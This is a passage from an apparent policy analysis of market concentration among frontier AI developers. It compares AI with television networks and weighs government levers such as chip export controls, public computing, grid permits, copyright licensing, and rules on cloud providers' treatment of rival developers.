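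Data could matter more if AI moves into work that a computer cannot easily simulate. Goldstein and Salib imagine a model learning an electrician's job by watching through a camera and directing a person's hands. A company with thousands of electricians as customers would then have an advantage in training. But they suspect that a developer might have to pay people to teach its model, instead of getting that training data from its customers at no charge.

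Web data has become harder to get. Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that 79 per cent of American news sites had blocked OpenAI's data-gathering programs. Developers that copied the web early faced fewer restrictions than a newcomer would today. Newcomers can partly make up for this with distillation and artificially generated text.

### When a few months are not enough

A steady lag in months can hide a growing gap in ability. In Mozilla's figures, the 4.4-month lag means that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can:

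ratio = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time) = 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

If AI sped up AI research so much that task length doubled every 2.2 months, the same 4.4-month lag would leave followers much further behind in capability, because the leading models could handle tasks four times as long as the followers' models could.

The lag might also grow. Korinek and Vipra describe an "intelligence feedback loop" in which the company with the best internal models does its research faster, so its next model is further ahead. If the difficulty of finding improvements does not rise too fast, the leader could pull so far ahead that no one else could compete. They consider this loop specific to AI models, unlike economies of scale and feedback from user data, which also helped digital platforms become dominant.

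Followers can use AI in their research too, including the leaders' public models. The loop therefore helps a leader mainly through the models it keeps private and the computing it has for experiments. Davidson discusses techniques that only work in very large runs. These might slow the leader a little, since small experiments would miss them, but he expects this effect to be minor. The evidence so far does not show a runaway leader. The general lag has stayed at three to four months while AI has taken over more of the leading companies' programming. A single long, private lead could change that, and public measurements might not reveal it for months.

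The other threat to followers is that customers may pay mostly for the best models. Goldstein and Salib argue that a leader can charge high prices only for tasks that no open model can yet do, and that followers keep shrinking this set of tasks. They are probably right about any particular task. Mozilla finds that open and closed models can both handle tasks of under eight hours, but only closed models can handle tasks of eight to twelve hours. But the set grows again whenever a leader releases a better model, and the tasks in it may be the most valuable ones. The leaders' share of spending has risen even as open models took almost half the tokens on one large marketplace, which suggests that these tasks are the most valuable.

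Followers may not keep their price advantage on easier tasks either. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, points out that leading companies also make old levels of performance cheaper. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 cost about 30 cents a question to score 75 per cent on a hard science test. By mid-2026, a small OpenAI model did about as well for 0.04 cents a question. A follower that matches last year's model therefore has to compete with a newer, cheaper model from the leader that performs about as well. Mozilla puts the best open model at 60 per cent of the price of the leading closed model, but the more relevant comparison is with the leader's smaller models.

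Goldstein and Salib would accept some lasting profit for the leaders. They draw on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, whose work on innovation won a Nobel Prize in 2025. Firms have little reason to improve if they face no competition, and little reason to pay for improvements they cannot profit from, so innovation is greatest between these extremes. On this view, a lead of a few months is about right, because the company profits from the model it paid for but soon has to build another.

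The argument depends on profits large enough to pay for the next model, which is hard to reconcile with the accompanying scenario for 2045. In that scenario, each of four AI companies has revenue of $10 trillion a year but charges little more than the cost of running its models, leaving a profit of about 1 per cent, or $100 billion. If that margin also has to cover training, it may be too small. If training is already among the costs, prices must be well above running costs and the companies have more market power than the scenario allows. The scenario is a thought experiment, but followers still depend on some company finding it worthwhile to develop the leading models.

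Buyers may also disagree about which model is best. Goldstein and Salib expect some buyers to prefer one developer's product for writing code and another's for mathematics, and to pay for both. Such differences allow several leading developers to coexist even when one firm could serve everybody more cheaply.

### What corresponds to television's outlets

Television programmes had the same kind of fixed costs as AI models, so two networks always spent more on them than one would have. But once outlets became plentiful, Fox survived, and dozens of cable networks operated with small audiences and small budgets. This suggests that fixed costs were not the decisive constraint on new networks.

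Like specialist television channels, AI developers that trail the leaders survive on smaller budgets, but general-purpose models leave less need for specialists. A channel that showed only music videos offered something a network did not, whereas one AI model can write code, plan a holiday and check a contract. Korinek and Vipra expect this breadth to favour large developers. A closer parallel may be the market for mass audiences, where only four large broadcast networks lasted.

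In AI, the closest counterpart to a broadcast station is computing capacity for serving users. A developer without enough chips has to spread its training costs over fewer queries, just as a network without enough stations had to spread its programme costs over fewer homes. But an AI developer can lower its training costs by waiting. A follower that trains a year later for 35 per cent of the leader's cost needs only 35 per cent of the leader's queries to match its training cost per query. Waiting did not lower costs for a fourth network in 1980, because it had to compete with the programmes the other three channels showed that evening.

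Computing power is scarce at present. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Long contracts make this harder for newcomers, since chips promised to Anthropic for years ahead are not available to anyone else. The $895 billion in commitments could therefore help to keep followers small during a shortage, though they do little to show that AI is a natural monopoly.

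The shortage of computing power is still milder than the shortage of television channels was. A developer can rent a few thousand chips, serve a modest number of customers and add more later, while a would-be network needed good stations in almost every large city at once. Suppliers can also build more chips and data centres when prices rise, but a network could not have created another VHF channel at any price.

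## Government levers over AI's inputs: chips, cloud capacity, electricity and data

The FCC allocated television channels and could have made room for a fourth network by amending its table of assignments. No government allocates the chips, data centres, electricity and training data that AI developers need the way the FCC allocated channels. Private companies make the chips and own most of the data centres, and several of the most important chip suppliers are foreign. A government can still forbid a sale, pay for a factory, approve a power line or change what the law lets a developer copy. A sales ban works within days but only takes supply away from someone, while measures that add supply usually take years.

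### Export controls on chips

Export controls are the lever most like spectrum policy, because officials decide who may have the scarce input. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and equipment for making them. It tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. The rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so the United States can restrict chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan.

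In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). In January, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule under which it would consider such sales case by case instead of presuming to refuse them. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia nonetheless stopped selling AI chips to China in November. Nvidia's newly appointed chair, Harvey Jones, said that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace".

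In the same month a new rule closed a gap in the controls. Chinese companies had been able to rent, in data centres abroad, chips that they could not import. BIS (2026) said the rule would stop companies from using remote access to get round the existing restrictions. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the limit works out as follows:

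989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 units per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Leading training runs use tens of thousands of chips or more. The limit applies to each data centre or group of linked data centres. A Chinese developer could still rent chips at several unconnected sites and use them to answer users' queries, but not for one large training run.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States. The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local newcomers. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, already owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

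Washington has also tried to control the models themselves. A January 2025 rule would have required licences to export the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration dropped it before its main obligations took effect, but the underlying law remained in force. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone (*Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026) until 1 July. A government can therefore take a frontier developer's products off the market quickly, but adding a developer is much harder.

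### Whether the controls slowed Chinese developers

The controls have left China short of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute made since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips that China makes itself. Huawei, the main Chinese chip designer, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Controls on chipmaking equipment raise Huawei's costs. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, so developers in China prefer Western chips when they can get them.

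Many AI chips have reached China illegally. Epoch AI estimates that the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s were smuggled into the country through 2025. Its middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI compute in China. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Limited capital also contributes to Chinese developers' shortage of compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan attributed the constraints on Chinese start-ups to both export controls and limited capital. Lifting the controls would therefore close only part of the gap.

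The controls' effect on the quality of Chinese models is harder to see. On Epoch AI's capability index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. Nobody knows what the lag would have been without the controls. But if the growing gap in computing power had crippled Chinese research, the lag should have widened, and Raschka estimates that the best Chinese open model of late 2026 was only about two months behind when it appeared. Anthropic competes with these developers and supports the controls, which it says have helped preserve the American lead in compute, but it concedes that Chinese laboratories are "not far behind" in the intelligence of their models.

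The shortage seems to hurt Chinese developers most when they serve users. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, suspended new subscriptions in July 2026 because it lacked computing power, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *US-Chinese AI model*, a summary of a report in the South China Morning Post. A developer can get around the shortage by publishing its model's parameters so that other companies can run the model on their own chips, though it gives up most of the revenue.

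Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, tested whether the controls pushed Chinese developers towards open models. They counted how often programmers forked projects related to language models, meaning copied them in order to change them. In the weeks around major American policy announcements, forks of Chinese projects rose by 0.143 per project per week and forks of American ones by 0.012. After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers also shifted towards methods that save computing power, such as compressing models.

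This is evidence of an association, as Jin and colleagues note, and other causes could explain part of it. The Chinese government had encouraged open collaboration since 2015. OpenAI launched ChatGPT only weeks after the October 2022 controls, which set off a rush into language models everywhere. Comparing Chinese projects with American ones accounts for the part of that rush that both countries shared, but China may have had more catching up to do.

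DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on Nvidia's H800, a chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with the first American restrictions. Its engineers found ways to use less computing, but they also had legal access to a good chip that later rules banned.

The controls probably slowed the growth of Chinese AI companies more than the improvement of their models, and they strengthened a turn to efficiency and openness that had already begun. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from a US commission on relations with China, also describes China as only partly constrained, with an AI industry organised around open development. That openness makes the model market less concentrated outside China as well. Grogan points out that the controls limit the hardware China can build but don't stop its open models from competing worldwide. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that the United States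 also cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing a model it has already trained.

### Paying for chip factories

Subsidies can add chip supply, but slowly. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in incentives for companies to build or expand chip factories in the United States. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020, before the act passed, and began mass production there in late 2024.

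Such a factory changes where TSMC makes chips but doesn't give Nvidia a second supplier. It also needs ASML's lithography machines, so a government that wanted to double the output of advanced chips would have to persuade ASML to expand too. Packaging and high-bandwidth memory are also in short supply, according to an S&P Global Market Intelligence analysis cited by ABC News. Extra factories for logic chips do little good while these shortages limit production.

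A government could require a subsidised chip factory to reserve some of its output for small developers, as the FCC reserved channels for educational stations. But TSMC makes accelerators for Nvidia, and Nvidia decides who buys them. The requirement would have to bind Nvidia, which could avoid it by ordering from factories that took no subsidy.

### Why China refines most of the minerals

Chips and data centres also depend on minerals, and China refines most of several important ones. If the ore existed only in China, other governments could do little except stockpile it. Akimitsu tested whether it does by comparing which countries have reserves, meaning deposits that a company could profitably mine at current prices, with which countries process the ore.

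| Mineral | China's share of reserves | China's share of refining |
|---|---|---|
| Graphite | 32 per cent | 93 per cent |
| Rare earths | 52 per cent | 90 per cent |
| Cobalt | 1.3 per cent | 79 per cent |

For every mineral with reported reserves, mining was more concentrated than reserves, and where refining figures were available, refining was the most concentrated stage. Congo has half the world's cobalt reserves and mines most of the metal, but China refines it.

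Gallium is the clearest case. It occurs in small amounts in bauxite, the ore of aluminium, and manufacturers recover it while processing that ore. Western plants process about a third of the world's alumina, the intermediate product, but recover almost none of the gallium. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese supplies arrived, leaving China to produce almost all of the world's output, which is only about 900 tonnes a year. China began requiring export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024.

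Akimitsu concludes that the concentration was built, so industrial policy can change it. The figures rule out geology as the main explanation, except perhaps for cobalt mining. They are weaker evidence that government policy built the concentration, because cheap electricity and early investment by private companies could also have drawn refining to China. His account relies on two decades of Chinese investment, which gave refiners there experience that newcomers lack.

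Private companies outside China hesitate to build refineries because an established Chinese refiner could cut its prices until the new refineries failed. A government can remove that risk by promising to buy the output or guaranteeing a minimum price. Companies can recover gallium without a new mine by adding equipment to existing alumina plants, and such projects have been announced in several countries since 2023. A new mine on a known deposit takes four to five years to build, and a refinery can take longer.

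The 1952 channel plan also created a concentration that better policy could have avoided, and undoing it would have let in new networks. More gallium refineries would protect existing chipmakers against a cut-off, but they would hardly lower the price of a chip, so they would not help a new AI developer enter the market.

### Public computing programmes

A government can also supply computing power itself. Narechania and Sitaraman's remedies for concentration in AI include "public options", which are publicly run services that compete with private ones. The television counterpart was public broadcasting, which had reserved channels but drew only a few per cent of viewing.

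The US National Science Foundation began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024. The pilot gives researchers time on computers that government agencies and companies contribute. The task force that designed the resource proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years. In March 2024 India's government approved about $1.25 billion over five years for a national AI programme that included at least 10,000 chips for start-ups and researchers to use. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for several "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each.

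For scale, the table divides each sum by $500 million, the estimated cost of training GPT-4.5, and by $5 billion, the cost Anthropic's chief executive had expected for later training runs.

| Programme | Planned public money | Runs at $500 million | Runs at $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | $1.25 billion | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| US research resource, as proposed | $2.6 billion | 5.2 | 0.5 |
| European gigafactories | About $21 billion | 42 | 4 |

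These are lifetime totals that assume each programme spends all its money on training. The American proposal comes to $433 million a year, less than the estimated cost of GPT-4.5, and the programme has to share it among many research projects. It can help universities study AI, but it is too small to create a frontier developer. The European fund could pay for a few very large runs if it went to one or two companies, but it would produce many smaller models if it were spread across hundreds of users.

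Private spending is far larger. ABC News reports that the International Energy Agency found that five technology companies spent over $400 billion on capital projects in 2025 and expected the figure to rise by 75 per cent in 2026, to about $700 billion. The whole European fund equals about 5 per cent of their 2025 spending.

A government could get more from the same money by renting computing capacity for a few promising newcomers instead of building it. It would have to choose the companies, as the FCC chose between rival applicants for a channel, and established developers would lobby for a share. During a shortage, it would also be bidding against other newcomers for chips.

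### Grid connections and permits

Of AI's inputs, electricity comes closest to a physical limit that officials could ease. In the United States, a new power station can't connect to the grid until the grid operator has studied its effects and worked out who will pay for any upgrades. Akimitsu reports that a typical new power station now waits about five years, compared with under two in 2008. Projects with a combined capacity of about 2,600 gigawatts are waiting, which is about five times the average output of American power stations in 2025 (4,430 terawatt-hours over the year, or about 506 gigawatts). Developers will never build many of these projects, and solar and wind farms produce well below their full capacity, but the queue still contains far more power than data centres need. Data centres used 4.4 per cent of American electricity in 2023, and forecasts for 2028 range from 6.7 to 12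 per cent.

Faster approval would help only up to a point, because new transmission lines can take four to eight years to build. Authority is also divided among grid operators, which run the queues, states, which approve most lines and power stations, and local governments, which decide where a data centre may go.

Faster permits also tend to help the largest companies first. In July 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to speed up reviews for AI data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power. That is enough to run about 70,000 H100 chips, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the server and cooling. A newcomer that rents a few thousand chips gains only if the big sites add enough capacity to lower rental prices.

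Cheaper electricity alone would do little for newcomers. Electricity is the largest running cost of a model, but Akimitsu notes that chips and other hardware cost much more over the life of a data centre. Policy can help instead by letting developers connect their chips to power sooner.

### Copyright and the price of training data

AI developers are in a similar position to cable operators before the compulsory licence of 1976, except that the courts have not fully settled whether AI developers need permission to use copyrighted work.

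In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled for AI companies on different grounds. One held that Anthropic's training on lawfully bought books was fair use, the exception in copyright law that allows some copying without permission, but he refused to excuse its collection of pirated books. The other ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had not shown that its models harmed the market for their books, and he warned that such training would often be illegal. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion over the pirated books, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 titles, and the court gave the settlement final approval in July 2026.

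A newcomer would not have to match the payment to train on books. Under the Anthropic ruling, a developer may buy one copy of each book, scan it and train on the result. At an illustrative $20 each, 500,000 used books would cost $10 million before scanning, and training a leading model costs many times that.

The ROSS case is less favourable to newcomers. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, trained a legal search tool on case summaries from Westlaw, a much larger competitor. In September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that this was not fair use. The court distinguished the tool from generative AI, as The Rio Times reports in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (November 2026), so the ruling does not decide the cases against OpenAI and others. ROSS had closed in 2021, five years before the ruling, saying the lawsuit had left it unable to raise money.

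If courts or Congress required payment, the form of payment would matter more than the principle. Barnett (2026), in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, observes that individual licences are practical mainly for the largest owners and the largest AI companies. OpenAI has signed agreements with News Corp, the Associated Press and Reddit, among others, but negotiating with millions of separate authors would cost more than most of their works are worth. Suppose a set of negotiated licences costs a flat $100 million, and compare it with a cable-style royalty of 1 per cent of revenue:

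| | Leader with $65 billion in revenue | Newcomer with $50 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Flat licences | $100 million, 0.15 per cent of revenue | $100 million, 200 per cent of revenue |
| Royalty | $650 million | $500,000 |

Flat fees for data would heavily favour the leader. Data owners might charge newcomers less, but would have little reason to spend time on small contracts. Under a compulsory royalty, each company would pay in proportion to its size, and newcomers could use all the data the leaders use.

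The 1976 system would be hard to copy, however. A cable operator carried whole programmes, so the Copyright Royalty Tribunal could see whose work it had used, whereas a model learns a little from each of millions of documents. A revenue-based royalty would also collect little from developers of open-weight models, who may earn almost nothing even from popular ones. Royalties paid mainly by American companies would give foreign competitors an advantage, because Chinese developers, as Grogan notes, work under different rules on data access.

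The European Union takes a middle course, allowing commercial data mining unless the copyright owner opts out in a machine-readable form. A newcomer can use everything else for free, but the owners most likely to opt out have the most valuable material, and perhaps only large developers can afford to license it. Barnett favours stronger copyright, arguing that writers and publishers will produce less high-quality work if they are not paid. That could justify some burden on new developers, but does not reduce it.

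Leading developers that trained their models before these disputes have a lasting advantage only if copying becomes more expensive later. Distillation reduces that advantage, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has threatened sanctions against Chinese companies that use it illicitly on American models.

### How many frontier developers each lever could add

Besen and colleagues cited studies suggesting that a better channel plan could have supported one to three more television networks. A comparable estimate for AI has to be rougher, because money and research skill matter as well as inputs.

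| Lever | Who controls the input | Time to take effect | Frontier developers it might add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easing chip controls on China | US government and its allies | Months | One to three, all Chinese |
| Public computing for a few chosen companies | Governments that pay for it | Three to five years | One or two |
| Faster grid connections and permits | Grid operators and several levels of government | About five years | None or one |
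| A compulsory licence for training data | Courts and legislatures | Several years | None or one |
| New chip factories and mineral refineries | Foreign suppliers, Nvidia and China | Four years or more | None directly |

Easing chip export controls ranks highest because the potential competitors already exist. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba have strong researchers and models a few months behind the frontier, but they lack chips. While supply is short, some of the chips they bought would otherwise go to other developers, so the net gain might be closer to one competitor than three. The United States uses the controls to hold these companies back, which it values more than a less concentrated market.

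Public computing comes second, and its effect depends almost entirely on how the money is shared. Europe has the clearest chance because its fund could pay for several large training runs and it has established developers, such as Mistral, to carry them out. One such programme might sustain a single frontier developer for a few years, but that developer would then need customers or more subsidies to pay for its next model.

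Power and permits would mostly let existing developers grow faster. They might add a leading developer if a company with plenty of money and researchers, such as Meta, were held back mainly by a lack of sites. A compulsory licence for training data would do more to keep trailing developers in the market than to create new leaders, and it would be more useful if courts began to reject fair use for generative AI. Chip factories would take several years to help, and would then help every developer in proportion to what it could pay, so they would do little to change which companies lead.

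## Rules on how AI companies treat rivals and customers

Governments can also regulate how companies that sell cloud capacity or model access treat their customers, many of whom are also competitors. Google, for example, rents computers to developers whose models compete with its own. Narechania and Sitaraman propose rules like those for railways and telephone networks, and economists and competition authorities have suggested others.

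| Proposed rule | What it would require | Closest television rule |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | A cloud company could not also develop models | Fin-syn rules |
| Equal terms | A supplier would serve all buyers on the same published terms | Mandatory carriage of local stations on cable |
| Portability and interoperability | Customers could move their data and software to another supplier | All-Channel Receiver Act |
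| Limits on exclusive partnerships | A cloud company could not claim all of a developer's business | Prime Time Access Rule |
| Merger review | Authorities could block acquisitions | FCC review of ABC's takeover in 1953 |

The test for each of these rules is whether it would add independent suppliers of leading models or only divide profits among existing companies. The fin-syn rules mostly divided profits.

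### Why a supplier might give rivals worse service

Vertical foreclosure means using control of an input, or of a route to customers, to shut out rivals in a neighbouring market. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) formally models how this could happen in AI.

The model has one AI developer, several software companies that build applications on its AI, and consumers who choose among the applications. The developer sells the software companies access to its AI and also offers an application of its own. It first sets the price of access and the quality of service, such as speed and reliability, for itself and for each rival. The rivals then decide whether to enter. Finally, the companies choose how much work to put into their applications and what to charge, and consumers make their choice. An application's quality is

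Q = αq + (1 − α)e

where q is the quality of the AI service, e is the software company's own work and α is the weight of the AI service in the total.

If the developer gives rivals worse service, some of their customers move to its own application. But some rivals also close or switch to another supplier, and the developer loses the fees they paid. Besanson finds that the developer will serve rivals worse than itself when

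α × m × S × [(1 − S) + s] > p × ρ × η ÷ q

On the left, m is the profit margin on the developer's application, S is that application's market share, and s is each rival's share. On the right, p is the price of access, ρ is the chance that a rival enters, η measures how strongly that chance depends on service quality, and q is the quality rivals receive. The left side is the profit from customers gained, and the right side is the fees lost.

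Suppose a developer earns $100 million a year in fees from rival coding tools and could make an extra $15 million in profit on its own tool by slowing its service to them. If the rivals take a tenth of their business elsewhere, the developer loses $10 million in fees and comes out $5 million ahead. If they take a quarter elsewhere, it loses $25 million and is $10 million worse off.

The condition also shows a danger in regulating only prices. A cap on access prices would reduce what the developer loses when rivals go elsewhere, so it would have more reason to serve them poorly.

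The assumption of a single supplier matters a great deal in Besanson's model. Besanson defends it by arguing that many business customers build their software around one AI model and cannot switch cheaply. But the leading developers compete with each other, and many OpenRouter customers already buy from more than one. A software company that gets poor service from one developer can often move to another, and the developer that weakened it would share the benefit with other developers' applications. Besen and Krattenmaker's colleagues on the network inquiry raised a similar objection to the fear that one network would withhold reruns from independent stations. Besanson's model therefore fits best where a product depends on features that only one developer offers. It does not cover several developers giving rivals worse service at the same time.

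Besanson also estimates the gap between the service each company would give itself and the service it would give rivals, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimates are 0.27 for Google, 0.20 for OpenAI and 0.02 for Anthropic's consumer business, but they do not follow from the formula. The gap should equal the left side of the condition minus the right, divided by a cost factor that Besanson sets at 1. With Besanson's values for Google (α = 0.8, m = 0.4 and 20 rivals), the left side cannot exceed about 0.08, whatever the market shares. The ranking depends heavily on how many other products each company controls, which is not in the formula. The model is useful for showing when foreclosure would be profitable, but not for measuring how much to expect.

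Direct evidence of foreclosure is also lacking. Anthropic's Claude Code had 54 per cent of the market for AI programming tools in early 2026 and competed with tools, such as Cursor, that use Anthropic's models. Besanson knew of no public evidence that Anthropic favoured its own product. An auditor could check for favouritism by sending identical requests through a developer's own application and through the interface it sells to others. Repeating the test over several months could distinguish deliberate neglect from temporary shortages.

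### Separating cloud companies from model developers

Narechania and Sitaraman think separation would be most useful between cloud computing and the layers that depend on it. They cite as precedent the Hepburn Act of 1906, which stopped American railways from carrying goods produced by companies in which they had a stake. A railway that owned a mine could otherwise have favoured its own coal. Such a rule is easy to enforce, because regulators only have to check whether a company is in the forbidden business.

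Google would have to give up either its cloud business or its Gemini models. The split would not add a developer, because a separate Gemini company would be the same competitor under a new owner. Something similar happened when CBS spun off its syndication business as Viacom. But the comparison with fin-syn is limited, because a syndicator could sell finished programmes without making new ones, whereas a model developer needs money and chips for its next model, and Gemini gets both from Google.

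A ban that covered shareholdings could have reduced the number of leading developers. According to *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a 2025 staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. Barnett argues that without Microsoft's money and computers, OpenAI might still be a relatively unknown start-up. OpenAI might have found other investors, but few could have supplied both.

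Separating chips from cloud computing could also backfire. Goldstein and Salib point out that Google's own chips compete with Nvidia's, so a rule against cloud companies designing chips would remove one of the few alternatives. Narechania and Sitaraman acknowledge that regulators could keep chips and cloud computing together and separate both from models.

The strongest argument for separation is that newcomers would no longer have to buy computing from a competitor. Narechania and Sitaraman cite research on "kill zones", markets where investors avoid start-ups because they expect a dominant platform to crush them. Separation might therefore bring in new developers, but other investors would have to replace the billions that cloud companies now provide.

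### Equal terms for every buyer

An equal-terms rule would let Google keep both businesses but require its cloud to treat Gemini like any other customer. Narechania and Sitaraman propose requiring cloud companies to accept all customers at uniform, published prices. They suggest similar rules for model developers, and for chip companies while chips are scarce. They consider these rules harder to enforce than separation, since regulators would have to monitor how a company behaves or rely on complaints from customers afraid to upset their supplier.

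Besanson proposes a narrower version. It would apply only to a company that many others depend on, that competes with its own customers, whose customers cannot easily leave, and that gives rivals measurably worse service. The company would have to publish its response times and error rates, and a regulator would tolerate a gap in service of perhaps 10 to 15 per cent. The company would also have to explain any decision to reserve its strongest models for selected customers. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only about 12 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual cybersecurity skills. Besanson thinks this would have been acceptable because Anthropic published its reasons, included competitors such as Google and Microsoft, and committed to a wider release once safeguards were ready.

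Cable systems had to carry every local station, which was easy to check and cost them little once the wire was in place. Equal treatment is harder to check for an AI service, because its speed can vary from hour to hour, and every extra customer uses chips. During a shortage, a regulator enforcing equal terms would have to decide who should go without. Selling to the highest bidder would favour the leading developers, while giving each customer a fixed allowance would favour newcomers.

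Equal terms for model access would mainly help companies that build applications, not companies that train leading models. They might also help developers trying to catch up, because a leading developer that had to serve everyone could find it harder to stop them from distilling its models, unless the rule let it refuse to serve them.

A rule requiring equal terms for cloud capacity has a better chance of adding a leading developer. There is some evidence for this from television, where cable made UHF stations easier to receive and Fox later built its network largely from them. But uniform prices would end the computing discounts that the FTC staff found in partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers, and a newcomer might need such a discount to get started.

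### Making it easier to switch

Telephone companies had to connect calls to one another's customers. Without that rule, a new company could have offered calls only to its own few customers. Telephone companies later also had to let customers keep their numbers when they switched. Narechania and Sitaraman see both rules as models for AI.

AI models have this problem to a lesser degree. A programmer using a marketplace such as OpenRouter can already switch models easily. Moving a company's documents, access permissions and instructions for AI agents out of one supplier's products is harder. In October 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) raised concerns that Microsoft made it too difficult for customers to switch services (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*).

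The All-Channel Receiver Act made it easier for viewers to switch to UHF stations, but the stations that opened afterwards were not enough to support a fourth network. Portability could similarly help trailing AI developers compete for customers who stay with a leader out of habit or inconvenience. It would probably not turn one of them into a leader unless those customers brought in enough revenue to pay for much larger training runs.

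Narechania and Sitaraman also suggest requiring competitors to use federated learning, in which several companies train a shared model while each keeps its own data. This would spread any advantage from user data among them, though the benefit would be small if Goldstein and Salib are right that such data now matters little.

### Limits on exclusive partnerships

The FTC required Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents about their partnerships. Its staff found that the cloud companies received significant shares of the developers' equity or revenue and, in some cases, exclusive rights or a say in decisions. The developers also had to spend a large part of the investment on their investor's cloud services.

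This "circular spending" reduces the investor's risk. Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion in a developer, which must spend $3 billion of it on the cloud company's computing services. If those services cost $1.8 billion to provide, the cloud company makes $1.2 billion on them, so its net outlay is $2.8 billion. The developer gets computing power but has less freedom to buy it elsewhere.

The staff worried that the partnerships could lead cloud companies to limit computing for other developers and could make it harder for partners to switch providers. They also worried that cloud companies might use their partners' confidential information to improve their own models. The staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported publishing the report but objected to its discussion of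 possible effects on competition. He thought three partnerships, studied in under a year, were too little evidence for predictions about the industry.

The best-known exclusive arrangement ended without a rule against it. Barnett reports that OpenAI at first had to use Microsoft as its only cloud provider. In January 2025 this became a right of first refusal, under which OpenAI had to give Microsoft the chance to provide cloud services before buying them elsewhere. Microsoft gave up that right in October 2025. By then OpenAI had signed deals with Google Cloud and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave. The likelier reason for the change seems to be that OpenAI needed more computing than one supplier could provide, though regulators' interest may have encouraged it.

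The Prime Time Access Rule limited how much of an affiliate's evening a network could fill. An evening has a fixed number of hours, so the hours a network gave up were open to others. Data centres can expand, so one developer's contract for capacity does not permanently exclude another developer. During a shortage, however, their capacity is more like the fixed hours of an evening.

A ban on exclusive deals would mostly help existing developers, by letting them bargain with several cloud companies. To help newcomers, a rule would have to stop cloud companies from promising too much capacity to a few large customers. A contract can commit that much capacity without an exclusivity clause, as Anthropic's roughly $895 billion in spending commitments shows. Limiting such contracts might free some chips for newcomers, but cloud companies rely on the contracts to justify building data centres.

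### Merger review

The FTC staff noted that the partnerships left open the possibility that a cloud company could buy its partner outright. By Menlo Ventures' estimates, Anthropic received 55 per cent of American companies' spending on model access in 2026 and Google 9 per cent. If Google bought Anthropic, the HHI would rise by

2 × 55 × 9 = 990 points

and that spending would be divided mainly between two suppliers instead of three. If the buyer were a cloud company with no model sales, the HHI would not change at all. A competition authority would have to show that the buyer could harm rivals by favouring its new subsidiary, and the conditions in Besanson's model suggest what evidence to look for.

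Companies can also acquire a rival's abilities without buying it. Barnett reports that the US Justice Department opened an investigation into a deal in which Google hired key staff from the chatbot developer Character.AI. In its lawsuit over Google's search business, the department first asked the court to make Google sell its investments in AI developers. It later dropped that request and asked only that Google report every new AI investment, including those too small for ordinary merger review.

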